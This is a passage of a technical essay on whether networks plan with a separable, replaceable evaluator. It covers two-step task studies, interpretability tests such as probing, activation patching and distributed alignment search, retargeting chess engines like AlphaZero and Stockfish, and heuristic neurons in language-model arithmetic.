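A food devaluation test works only once per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which values change all the time, so that every trial is a small revaluation test. Seventeen people each played 201 trials. On each trial they first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to one coloured state 70% of the time and to a second coloured state 30% of the time, and option B had the reverse probabilities. In the coloured state they chose again between two options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly through the experiment.

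The task separates two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner raises the value of whatever it did before a reward and lowers it after a failure. A model-based learner keeps a model of which option leads where and works out each option's value from the states it leads to. Suppose both kinds of learner value everything at 0.5. They choose A, land in B's usual state by a rare transition, and win. The model-free learner raises its value for A and chooses A again. The model-based learner raises the value of the state it landed in, say to 0.75, and computes

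A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, even though choosing A just led to a reward, because B is more likely to lead back to the rewarded state. The two learners tend to respond to the four possible outcomes of a trial as follows.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | repeats its choice | repeats its choice |
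| Reward after a rare transition | repeats its choice | switches |
| No reward after a common transition | switches | switches |
| No reward after a rare transition | switches | repeats its choice |

People's choices showed both model-free and model-based learning. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based account predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Individuals varied a good deal, and the model-based pattern was clear in only 10 of the 17 participants.

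### A trained network with the planner's pattern

Researchers can also give the two-step task to a neural network. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) is the earlier of two reports on a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from one step to the next and so can remember previous trials. A model-free algorithm trained the network's weights on a modified version of the task that made planning more worthwhile. The trained network showed the planner's pattern, but it performed at chance without information about its rewards as an input.

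The later report, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), explains this result as one learning algorithm creating another. Slow reward learning adjusts the weights until they implement a second, faster procedure that learns from reward through changes in the activations alone. This matters for the search debate because it shows that the algorithm inside a network can differ greatly from the one that trained it. It is less clear that the inner algorithm plans. The 2016 report qualifies its conclusion with the phrase "If interpreted following standard practice in neuroscience".

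### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues showed why the hedge matters by simulating a simplified task with two hidden situations. In the first, state a gave a reward 80% of the time and state b 20%. In the second, these chances were swapped. The situation changed every 50 trials. Option A led to state a, and option B to state b, 80% of the time.

One of their simulated agents treats the result of the last trial as a cue. After training, it follows four fixed rules:

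- reward in state a: choose A
- reward in state b: choose B
- no reward in state a: choose B
- no reward in state b: choose A

This is a lookup table that never computes where an option leads, yet it produces the right-hand column of the table above. If the agent chose A, landed in b by a rare transition and won, its rule is to choose B, as a planner would. Longer records of its choices distinguish it from a planner, because its choices depend only on the last trial, whereas a planner's also depend on earlier trials, with gradually decreasing weight.

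A more sophisticated agent removes even that clue. It uses all the recent trials to estimate the probability that a is currently the better state, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is probably better and B otherwise. Akam and colleagues call this the latent-state agent. In their simulations, it earned about as much as the model-based agent and behaved much like it. They could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. Real experiments provide far less data, and real subjects may mix strategies.

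Even a plain model-free learner can look like a planner if the analysis ignores the preferences it had before each trial. In the simplified task, it tends to choose well when it already has a strong preference, and good choices are followed by a common transition and a reward more often than bad ones are. Sorting trials by transition and reward therefore also sorts them by the strength of the earlier preference, which alone can produce the planner's pattern. Controlling for whether the last choice was good removes this effect, but does not distinguish the latent-state agent from a planner.

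A task that rewards planning gives a learner a reason to plan, but also a reason to acquire these habits. In the original task, Akam and colleagues found that the model-based and simple model-free agents won on 55.7% and 55.8% of trials, so planning brought no extra reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reached the same conclusion from its own simulations. Akam and colleagues' figures for the simplified task were 64.9% and 59.4%, and the lookup table also beat the simple model-free agents. A recurrent network that remembers past trials and practises such a task repeatedly could well learn the latent-state rule. Finding the planner's pattern in its choices can't rule this out.

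The same problem affects claims about language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave GPT-3 the two-step task in words and inferred from its choices that it relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which assesses a fine-tuned language model called Centaur, treats the task as requiring the ability to evaluate options through an internal model of the transitions. The latent-state agent is a counterexample, since it performs as well as the planner without evaluating options this way.

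A better behavioural test also changes which option leads where. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the common and rare transitions occasionally swapped, so a reward in state a no longer always favoured the same next choice. This rules out both of the habits above. It doesn't rule out every habit, because with two reward situations and two sets of transitions, a learner could in principle store a response for each of the four combinations, if it can work out which combination it is in.

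Behavioural tests can therefore rule out a lookup table that ignores whatever the experimenter changed. If a system adjusts immediately to values and situations far outside its training, it is also implausible that it relies on stored answers. But when the changes come from a small, familiar set, the system may have learned during training how to respond to them. The recurrent network was trained with changing rewards throughout, so its adjustment to them could be a learned response of this kind. A chess network receives only a position, so an experimenter cannot use the input to tell it that the aim is now to lose.

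### Internal tests, from weaker to stronger

Researchers who can read and edit activations can run four more tests, which correspond roughly to the four criteria for search. Each test gives stronger evidence for a separable evaluator than the one before it.

The weakest test is to decode the candidate options from the network's activations before it chooses one. If a probe finds only the option the network later picks, it shows that the choice forms early, which is also true of an amortized heuristic. The probe should also find options that the network later rejects. A bag of heuristics can still pass this test, because if some rules favor one move and others favor another, both moves will leave traces in the activations. A more demanding test is to probe for the consequences of a rejected option, such as the square a piece would have occupied three moves later. Rules that score moves directly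 don't need to represent these consequences.

The next test is to read out a score for each candidate. Here too, a bag of heuristics can give a positive result, because each option has a running total of votes. The two kinds of score should depend on different things. An evaluator that scores outcomes will give similar scores to two equally long routes to the same apple, however different the routes look, and both scores will change if the apple's value does. A total of votes depends on whichever features the rules respond to, so the two routes could easily get different totals.

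A score edit shows whether the numbers matter. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the candidates' scores, and suppose the experimenter adds an amount δ to the score of candidate j. If the network takes the highest score, its choice should switch to j once

s_j + δ > the highest score among the other candidates.

A small increase in score should be enough to make a close runner-up win, while a low-scoring option should need a large one, and the experimenter can calculate both in advance. If the choice switches at the predicted points, the scores are very probably the ones the network uses. But editing the vote totals in a bag of heuristics would give the same result, and editing the output scores in the last layer would work in almost any network. Editing the value of an outcome is more revealing. In a network with a separable evaluator, this should shift the score of every option that leads to that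 outcome, including in situations where the experimenter never tried the edit. In a bag of heuristics, changing one rule affects only the cases where that rule applies.

The swap test replaces the whole criterion and checks whether the system pursues the new one competently. Competence needs a yardstick. One option is to compare the edited network with the unedited one and with a network that someone trained for the new goal from the start. Suppose the unedited network happens to reach the new goal in 10% of trials, the specially trained one in 90% and the edited one in 70%. The edit has then closed

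(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 75%

of the gap. With a bag of heuristics, the figure should stay near zero, because the network either carries on as before or behaves erratically after an edit that has damaged it. An experimenter who measures only how often the network abandons the old goal may mistake this damage for success. Random edits of the same size provide a useful control, since they should disrupt the old behaviour without producing the new.

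### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A table of habits can pass a swap test if the network learned to respond to different goals in training. The latent-state agent, for example, stores a probability that state a is the better one. If an experimenter overwrote this number with a low value and held it there, the agent would immediately and competently pursue state b instead of a. It would look retargeted, although the edit had only selected the other of its two stored responses. If the transitions then reversed, so that option A usually led to b, the agent would keep choosing B, whereas a planner that knew about the reversal would switch to A.

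Habits can also be mistaken for a separate evaluator in networks that receive a goal as part of their input, such as an instruction or a marker on a map. Such a network may have learned a different set of habits for each goal and use the goal cue to select among them. Editing its internal copy of the cue would then change its behavior just as changing the input would, so a successful edit would not show that it has a separate evaluator. To guard against this, the experimenter can use goals that never occurred in training, for which the network would have no stored habits, or rearrange the surroundings after swapping the goal.

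The opposite error is to attribute a poor result to the evaluator when the generator caused it, as with the pruned searcher. The experimenter can check for this by supplying a missing option, for instance by copying in the activations that represent it. If the network gives this option a high score and takes it, the evaluator works and the generator caused the poor result. A low score points to a problem with the evaluator or a faulty copy. If the candidates are readable, the experimenter can also check whether they ever included the best option under the new goal.

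A probe can find signals that the network does not use, and it may also learn to work out the answer itself. One safeguard against the second problem is a control task, in which the researcher trains the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns them nearly as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites an example of the first problem, a language model in which a probe can read the moral framing of a question even though the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. A probe's finding is therefore best treated as a suggestion of where to intervene.

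### Interventions that create their own effect

Many current methods learn the interventions they use to test whether a network uses a signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this learning can produce much of the effect, so the effect alone may not settle whether the network uses the signal.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a version of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. DAS copies only an activation's component along a direction, which it trains until the copy makes the network give the first run's answer. Researchers often treat a larger change in the answer as better evidence that the direction carries the concept they are looking for. But on CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation at the same place, which is puzzling because the whole activation includes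 the component that DAS copies.

The explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states at some place in the network, and let w describe how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each component of the state. To a first approximation, copying the whole state changes the answer by w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

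(w · d)(d · Δ)

For example, a state might have just two components, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The runs differ only in the first component, but the answer depends on both. Copying the whole state changes the answer by 1, while copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207. That direction points partly along the second component, so the copy changes that component even though the runs don't differ there. DAS leaves out the rest of Δ, which would have contributed −0.207 and brought the total back to 1.

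If instead w = (0, 1), the answer does not depend on the only component in which the runs differ. Copying the whole state then leaves the answer unchanged, but copying only along the halfway direction changes it by 0.5. The intervention can therefore have an effect even where the network carries no relevant information.

A training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 language tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first looked at the network's last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with its usual objective, cross-entropy, exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to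 reward matching the effect of replacing the input but not exceeding it. From the same starting points, DAS now ended a median of 3% away from that effect.

In six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS moved the answer significantly further than copying the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 internal locations. In one film review, copying everything at the verb in a middle layer had 9% of the effect that replacing the input had on the model's judgement, while using the direction DAS had learned had 86%. Most of the extra effect ran through attention, which passes information between words in a transformer. When they held the attention pattern fixed, the learned direction's effect at the verb fell to about 9% too.

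DAS changed the answer at 4,300 locations where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, though some were much larger. When DAS was trained to match the effect of copying the whole state at the same location, its effect was close to that target. Training it to match the effect of replacing the whole input did not ensure this inside the network, because a single location normally carries only part of that effect.

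The study recommends measuring the effect of the whole-state copy wherever someone reports a learned effect, and reporting the ratio of the two effects. If the learned effect is larger, the excess should not count as stronger evidence about the location. If the whole-state copy has no positive effect, a learned effect there is not evidence that the network uses the location. Testing the learned direction on new examples does not replace this comparison, because a push that works for every example will also work for new ones. In the study, the excess persisted on many held-out examples.

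Suppose a researcher learns a direction that makes a network prefer move B to move A, and takes it to be the direction of B's score. To test this, they can find a similar position where the network prefers B without intervention, and copy the whole state at the same location from that run into the original run. If the network still chooses A, the learned direction may push the choice, but the researcher has not located the score.

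Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only base language models, without instruction training, and copied only one direction at a time inside the networks. They didn't test steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to the activations, or permanent edits to the weights. Their reference can also miss an effect that a network spreads over three or more parts of a sentence. Researchers disagree about what an effect beyond the whole-state copy means. Some call certain cases an illusion, while others think they may reveal real causal structure that the network does not use on the inputs in question. The distinction may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control a system, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the edit as proof that the network searches with a separable evaluator.

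Swap tests are harder to check in this way. The whole-state copy needs a run in which the network already does what the experimenter wants, and no such run exists for a goal the network has never pursued. Swap tests are also more likely to mislead, because a learned intervention with enough freedom can install a behaviour instead of redirecting one. Some researchers use ReFT, a method built on DAS, to fine-tune models. If someone trains an edit on thousands of examples of the new goal, the edit may have taught the network new heuristics. A swap is more convincing if the edit is small and comes from understanding the old criterion, without any training on the new behaviour. It is also more convincing if success takes a long series of different actions, because a direction that pushes towards one answer can change a single choice but can't steer a network through an unfamiliar maze, where the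 correct turn varies.

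## Chess engines, where the evaluator can be replaced by hand

Programmers wrote the search in a chess engine, so nobody has to look for it. Separate pieces of code propose moves, score positions and choose a move, and anyone can replace the scoring code. Engines are therefore the best case for retargeting a search. If retargeting one is still difficult, the cause can't be a failure to find the evaluator.

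### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network's policy head gives each move a probability, called the move's prior, and its value head scores the position from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine based on the same algorithm. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, its value head instead gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which the search converts into a single number, and an additional head estimates how many moves are left in the game.

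The search builds a tree of positions, with the current position at its root. The Lc0 primer describes a loop of three steps.

1. Start at the root and follow moves down the tree to a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Evaluate this position. The network supplies its value and the priors of the moves that lead on from it. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the value.
3. Carry the value back up to the root, adding one visit to each move on the path and updating that move's average value.

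When the loop stops, the engine plays the root move with the most visits. In step 1, the search picks at each position the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value, for the player making the move, of the positions the search has reached through it. P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to the position before the move. Programmers set the constant c, which controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the policy head favours and shrinks as a move gets more visits. The search therefore relies mostly on the policy head at first and on the values later.

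Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which follows continuations to some depth, calls an evaluation function on the positions at the end (the leaves), and works backwards, assuming each player picks the move that is best for them. It also skips branches that can't affect the choice. For example, if it has found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject another move as soon as it finds a reply that wins a rook for the opponent, without examining the other replies. In the 2017 tests, Stockfish searched about 70 million positions per second, compared with 80,000 for AlphaZero, which relied on its network to pick out the promising ones.

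The Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored each leaf by adding up weighted, hand-designed features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The Stockfish project removed this handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1 and now uses neural networks alone. The developers could make this change because the evaluation is a separate function that the search calls.

### A swap in numbers

Suppose engineers want AlphaZero to pursue something other than winning at chess. Its evaluator has two parts: the rules, which score finished games, and the value head, which estimates the results of unfinished ones. Changing the scoring rule may take one line of code, but the value head will still predict results under the old rule, so the engineers have to write or train a new one. Assume they do this perfectly and leave the policy head unchanged.

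In some position there are two moves, and c is 1.5.

| Move | Prior from the old policy | Value under the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Neglected move | 0.01 | 0.6 |

AlphaZero counts the Q of an unvisited move as 0. After 190 visits, all to the favourite, √N is 13.784 and the two moves score

favourite: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.99 × 13.784 / 191 = 0.2072
neglected move: 0 + 1.5 × 0.01 × 13.784 / 1 = 0.2068

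One visit later the scores are 0.2069 and 0.2073, and the search tries the neglected move for the first time. The move's Q jumps to 0.6, it receives every visit from then on, and after 383 total visits it is the most visited move. If its prior had been 0.001, the search would have first tried it after about 6,300 visits, and it would have taken the lead after about 12,600. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in its training games, which would be enough to find the better move with the original prior but not to try it even once with a prior of 0.001.

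The wait would be just as long if the neglected move were a forced win instead of being worth 0.6, because the search evaluates a move only by visiting it. A lower value for the favourite would shorten the wait. If the new criterion put the favourite at −0.1, the neglected move would first be tried after 50 visits, because an unvisited move is scored as a draw, which would then be better than the favourite. Lc0 instead starts an unvisited move at the current position's average value minus a reduction. If that average were 0.1 and the reduction 0.3, the wait would rise from 191 visits to 581.

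At AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions per second, even 6,300 visits take less than a tenth of a second, so the search can overcome a single neglected move quickly. A plan that requires several neglected moves is much harder to find. Suppose the value of 0.6 appears only after two neglected moves in a row, each with a prior of 0.01, and every other line is worth 0.1. Until the search finds the better line, it divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so the first neglected move gets about one in a hundred. The search must visit the position after that move 191 times before it tries the second neglected move, which takes about 19,000 visits at the root. Three such moves in a row take about 1.9 million. With priors of 0.001, three take about 6.3 billion visits, or about 22 hours. These figures leave out the opponent's replies.

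Engineers could avoid the wait by discarding the old policy and giving all moves equal priors. In the two-move example, the better move would then receive the second visit. But the search would lose the policy's considerable help in narrowing the options. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) estimates that AlphaZero's policy treats the equivalent of 2.6 × 10^12 equally likely sequences as plausible over the first 20 moves, ten by each player, compared with 1.6 × 10^28 if every legal move were equally likely. That is about four moves per turn instead of 26. Over the 20 moves, the policy supplies about 52 bits of selection before the search has evaluated anything. Rohin Shah objected to retargeting on the grounds that most of the selection might happen in the generator, and a great deal of it does in AlphaZero's openings.

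Learned guidance also saves a lot of computation outside chess. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to interpret simulated futures in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It needed about 1,400 simulated steps to solve 87% of levels, while Monte Carlo tree search with a perfect model of the puzzle needed about 25,000. An engine with a fully replaceable evaluator can still take a lot of computation to retarget, because much of its efficiency comes from proposals that training fitted to the old goal.

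### Stockfish and the pawns

Mark Xu made a similar objection about Stockfish in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His example was retargeting the engine to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so this goal is already met when the game begins, and it is better to read it as keeping as many pawns as possible. Xu argued that the heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer speed up the search, and that the endgame table would be useless. Finding replacements would probably take a separate learning process. He also thought it a substantial assumption that equally good heuristics exist for the new goal.

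Silver and colleagues list the shortcuts used by the 2016 version of Stockfish, so readers can check the objection against each one.

| Shortcut | What it does | After a switch to keeping pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta cuts | Skip branches that provably can't change the choice | Still valid |
| Killer and history heuristics | Try first the moves that worked well elsewhere in the same search | Adapt as the search runs |
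| Null-move pruning | Assumes that some real move is better than passing | Often wrong, since passing may be the best way to keep pawns |
| Capture ordering | Looks first at captures of valuable pieces by cheap ones | Often a poor order |
| Endgame table | Stores the best move for every position with up to six pieces, and some with seven | Useless until someone recomputes it |

Xu is right about the last three. The first two still work after the evaluator is replaced because they come from the structure of the search or from results it gathers as it runs. This supports John Wentworth's reply that a search can generate some of its own heuristics, for example by problem relaxation. But even the alpha-beta cuts assume that the opponent's goal is the opposite of the engine's. A retargeted Stockfish would expect its opponent to try to capture pawns, while a real opponent would still be trying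 to give checkmate.

Chess variants provide some evidence of how much difference a change makes. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of rules. Most of the alterations add or remove legal moves, for example by forbidding castling or letting pawns move sideways. Only one changes the goal without changing the legal moves. It makes stalemate, where a player has no legal move but is not in check, a win for the opponent instead of a draw.

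To compare two policies, Tomašev and colleagues sampled openings from one and measured the probability the other assigned them. In openings from the stalemate variant, the ordinary chess policy gives a typical move about 88% of the probability that the variant's own policy gives it. The figure is about 52% for the variant that forbids castling and 36% for the one that limits pawns to one square at a time. The ordinary policy would therefore work well as a move generator for stalemate chess, at least early in the game. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who assessed the games, found that the stalemate rule change mostly affects certain endgames.

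This is a very mild case of retargeting, since nearly the same play is best under the old and new goals until late in the game. It also doesn't test a swap directly, because Tomašev and colleagues never ran the ordinary policy inside a search with the new payoff, and they compared only openings, where stalemate hardly matters. A change of rules can damage the generator more. The ordinary policy gives a sideways pawn move a probability P of 0, so the exploration term stays at 0 however long the search runs. AlphaZero would try such a move only if every alternative scored below a draw.

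Fairy-Stockfish, an engine derived from Stockfish, is closer to a test of the objection. Users can invent a game by writing its rules in a configuration file, and the engine can play it immediately. According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength*, the engine usually reaches master level in variants it has never encountered, without any adaptation. The project gives no measurements for this claim, but it does for particular games. In shogi, it reports Elo ratings of about 2,700 with a handcrafted evaluation and about 3,800 with a trained network. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 1,000 points means 99.7%. In standard chess, the general code runs at less than half the speed of ordinary Stockfish, which lowers its rating by more than 100 points.

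Antichess reverses the goal of chess, since captures are compulsory and a player wins by losing every piece. Fairy-Stockfish plays it with the same basic search. This left room for improvement, and one release gained more than 100 Elo points in antichess and two other variants. Fairy-Stockfish suggests that a retargeted engine can play a new game competently with a general search and a rough evaluation, even without its specialized heuristics. But competent play can be far weaker than the best play, which was Xu's main concern.

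### How search results become a policy

AlphaZero's policy absorbs the old goal because training makes it imitate the search. After self-play games, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the final result z with the value head's prediction v. The second term sums over the moves a, where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to a move and p(a) is the probability the policy head gave it. This term is smallest when the two match. The last term, with its constant k, discourages large weights. Each round of training turns the results of search into an amortized heuristic, because the policy head learns to give in a single pass the visit shares that 800 simulations produced. The next search then starts from better priors.

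If engineers installed a new evaluator and let this loop continue, the policy would gradually learn the new goal too, provided the search sometimes tried the neglected moves. AlphaZero encourages this during training by adding random noise to the priors at the root. Training from scratch gives a rough upper limit on how much retraining would be needed. Silver and colleagues' chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialized processors generating the games.

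Chess engines keep much of their playing strength when their search is removed. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included engines both with and without search. The value-only players look one move ahead and choose the move that leads to the position the value head rates best.

| Engine | Policy head only | Value head only | Search with 400 simulations |
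|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Without search, Leela's policy head isn't much weaker than AlphaZero with search. Adding search to Leela's policy still gains 566 points, so the policy has not learned everything the search can do.

Ruoss and colleagues also amortized a search directly. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken 24 years to compute without parallel computing. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The largest was rated 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting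 positions appeared in the training data, so memorizing positions can't explain the result. Against other programs on the site, it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the Stockfish that supplied its training data.

The network had help in the games that earned its rating of 2,895. Stockfish's estimates count a checkmate in three moves and one in five as equally certain wins, so in a winning position the network might start one plan, switch to another on the next turn, and never finish the game. When the network's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played the one Stockfish preferred. Another rule kept the program from treating a move as winning if it would immediately cause a draw by repetition. Stockfish's own search can tell a quick mate from a slow one, and the need for the first fix shows that amortization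 left this ability out.

It is debatable whether this player is really searchless. The network takes a position and one legal move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. An ordinary program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The player therefore compares candidate moves by score, as a search does, and someone could even plug in a different network. But the network scores moves under a fixed goal and stores no separate value for winning that an engineer could change. To make the player try to lose its queen, someone would need billions of new estimates and another round of training. Stockfish could produce those estimates once it had a new evaluation, but the network trained on its old estimates would stay the same until it was retrained.

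Ruoss and colleagues also built two other players. In one, the program applies the rules to find the position after each legal move, and the network scores that position. This is a tree search one move deep, and its evaluator is easy to replace. If it were replaced with a simple count of pawns, the player would immediately start protecting its pawns, but would still look only one move ahead. In the other, the network was trained only to predict the move Stockfish would choose. It produces all its move probabilities in one pass, so the program around it has no evaluator to replace. With small networks, the player that scores moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the one that scores positions and 65.7% for the one that predicts Stockfish's move. Most of the move-scoring player's advantage came from having far more training examples.

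None of these players has a deep tree search outside the network, but any of the networks might do something like one inside a single pass. Ruoss and colleagues considered this when they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, because a search could unfold step by step across layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Depth helps up to a point, as it would if a search unfolded across layers, but also if heuristics needed several steps to work out which pieces attack and defend each other.

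## Arithmetic and Othello models that work by many small rules

Failing to find a search inside a network is only weak evidence that the network uses heuristics, but the heuristics hypothesis can also be tested directly. If a network uses a bag of heuristics, researchers should be able to state individual rules and predict which inputs each one responds to. Removing a rule should do the most harm to the cases it covers. Together, the rules should reproduce most of the network's behaviour, and its mistakes should occur when their combined effect favours the wrong answer. Researchers have tested these predictions on language models doing arithmetic and on a small network trained on the board game Othello.

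### How a language model adds

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. The models treat each number in this range as a single unit of text, so they had to produce the whole answer at once instead of digit by digit. Llama3-8B, the main subject, got about 95% of the problems right.

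Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter, replacing one component's activations at a time with those from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few attention heads had much effect, and these copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Blocks of neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, the circuit still achieved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep performance high.

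Each neuron becomes active for certain inputs and then adds its own fixed pattern to the network's state, which may raise the scores of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of the important neurons over all pairs of numbers and found five kinds of rule:

- an operand or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when divided by 5
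- an operand or the result has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place
- the two operands are equal, which in subtraction favours the answer 0
- in division, the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

The sum 42 + 212 = 254 matches the patterns of three of the four addition neurons that the study shows as examples. One, in layer 16, responds when the first number is at most about 50. Another, in layer 17, responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 42 and 212 do. Neurons like these seem to prepare information for later layers, and neither of the two directly promotes 254 as the answer. The third, in the last layer, responds to results in the 250s, and the ten answers it promotes most are 250 to 259.

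A simplified version with three rules, worth one point each, shows how such votes can identify a single answer. The result must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, because 2 + 2 = 4, and it must be even, because both operands are even.

| Answer | In the 250s | Remainder 4 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 264 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
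| 257 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 254 satisfies all three rules, though each rule alone also allows other numbers. Without the first rule, 254 would tie with 264 and many others. The real model has far more rules, which overlap and contribute unequally to the answer, so it should usually still answer correctly if one is removed.

Ablations support this. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had solved. Switching off the rule's neurons lowered accuracy on the covered problems by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and generally had less effect on the others. Then, for each problem, they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought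 accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. The rules also built up gradually during training, as one would expect if each new rule reduces the loss a little on its own.

The evidence from mistakes is weaker. In a sample of 50 solved and 50 failed problems, the failed ones had more applicable rules on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the failures. The rules' total push towards the correct answer was only slightly lower in the failed problems.

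*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) links a more specific kind of failure to a rule that models use to anticipate a carry, which is to check only the next digit. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry into the hundreds, but the units add up to 12 and push the tens over. A model that checks only the tens would begin its answer with 3 instead of 4. With two numbers, this error can occur only when the tens digits add up to 9. With four numbers, the units can carry up to 3, so it can occur whenever the sum of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9. Models that use this rule should therefore have more trouble with sums of more numbers, and Baeumel reports that all the models studied were limited in this way. For multiplication, Deng's *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* similarly concludes that models learn simple shortcuts first and more complex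 ones later, but never the general algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the kinds of rule by eye, and that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently. Later work suggests that the neurons are not specific to problems written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) located the important neurons in three Llama-3 models separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core that all three formats share. Sometimes a model solved a problem as code or in words but failed it in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none.

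This result is limited evidence about the rules, because the copied activations include those of layers where a probe can already read the answer. The transfer may simply have copied the answer. The rules also varied more across the three formats than the neurons did. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three, although the labels overlapped considerably.

### Many rules or one rotation

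The main challenge to the arithmetic finding comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and argue that all three use a single algorithm. On their account, a model represents a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T. Adding the angles of two numbers gives

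2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

which is the angle of their sum. For 42 + 35, the circle of 10 gives 2 + 5 = 7, the last digit, and the circle of 100 gives 77. Earlier researchers had found this "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained on simpler arithmetic.

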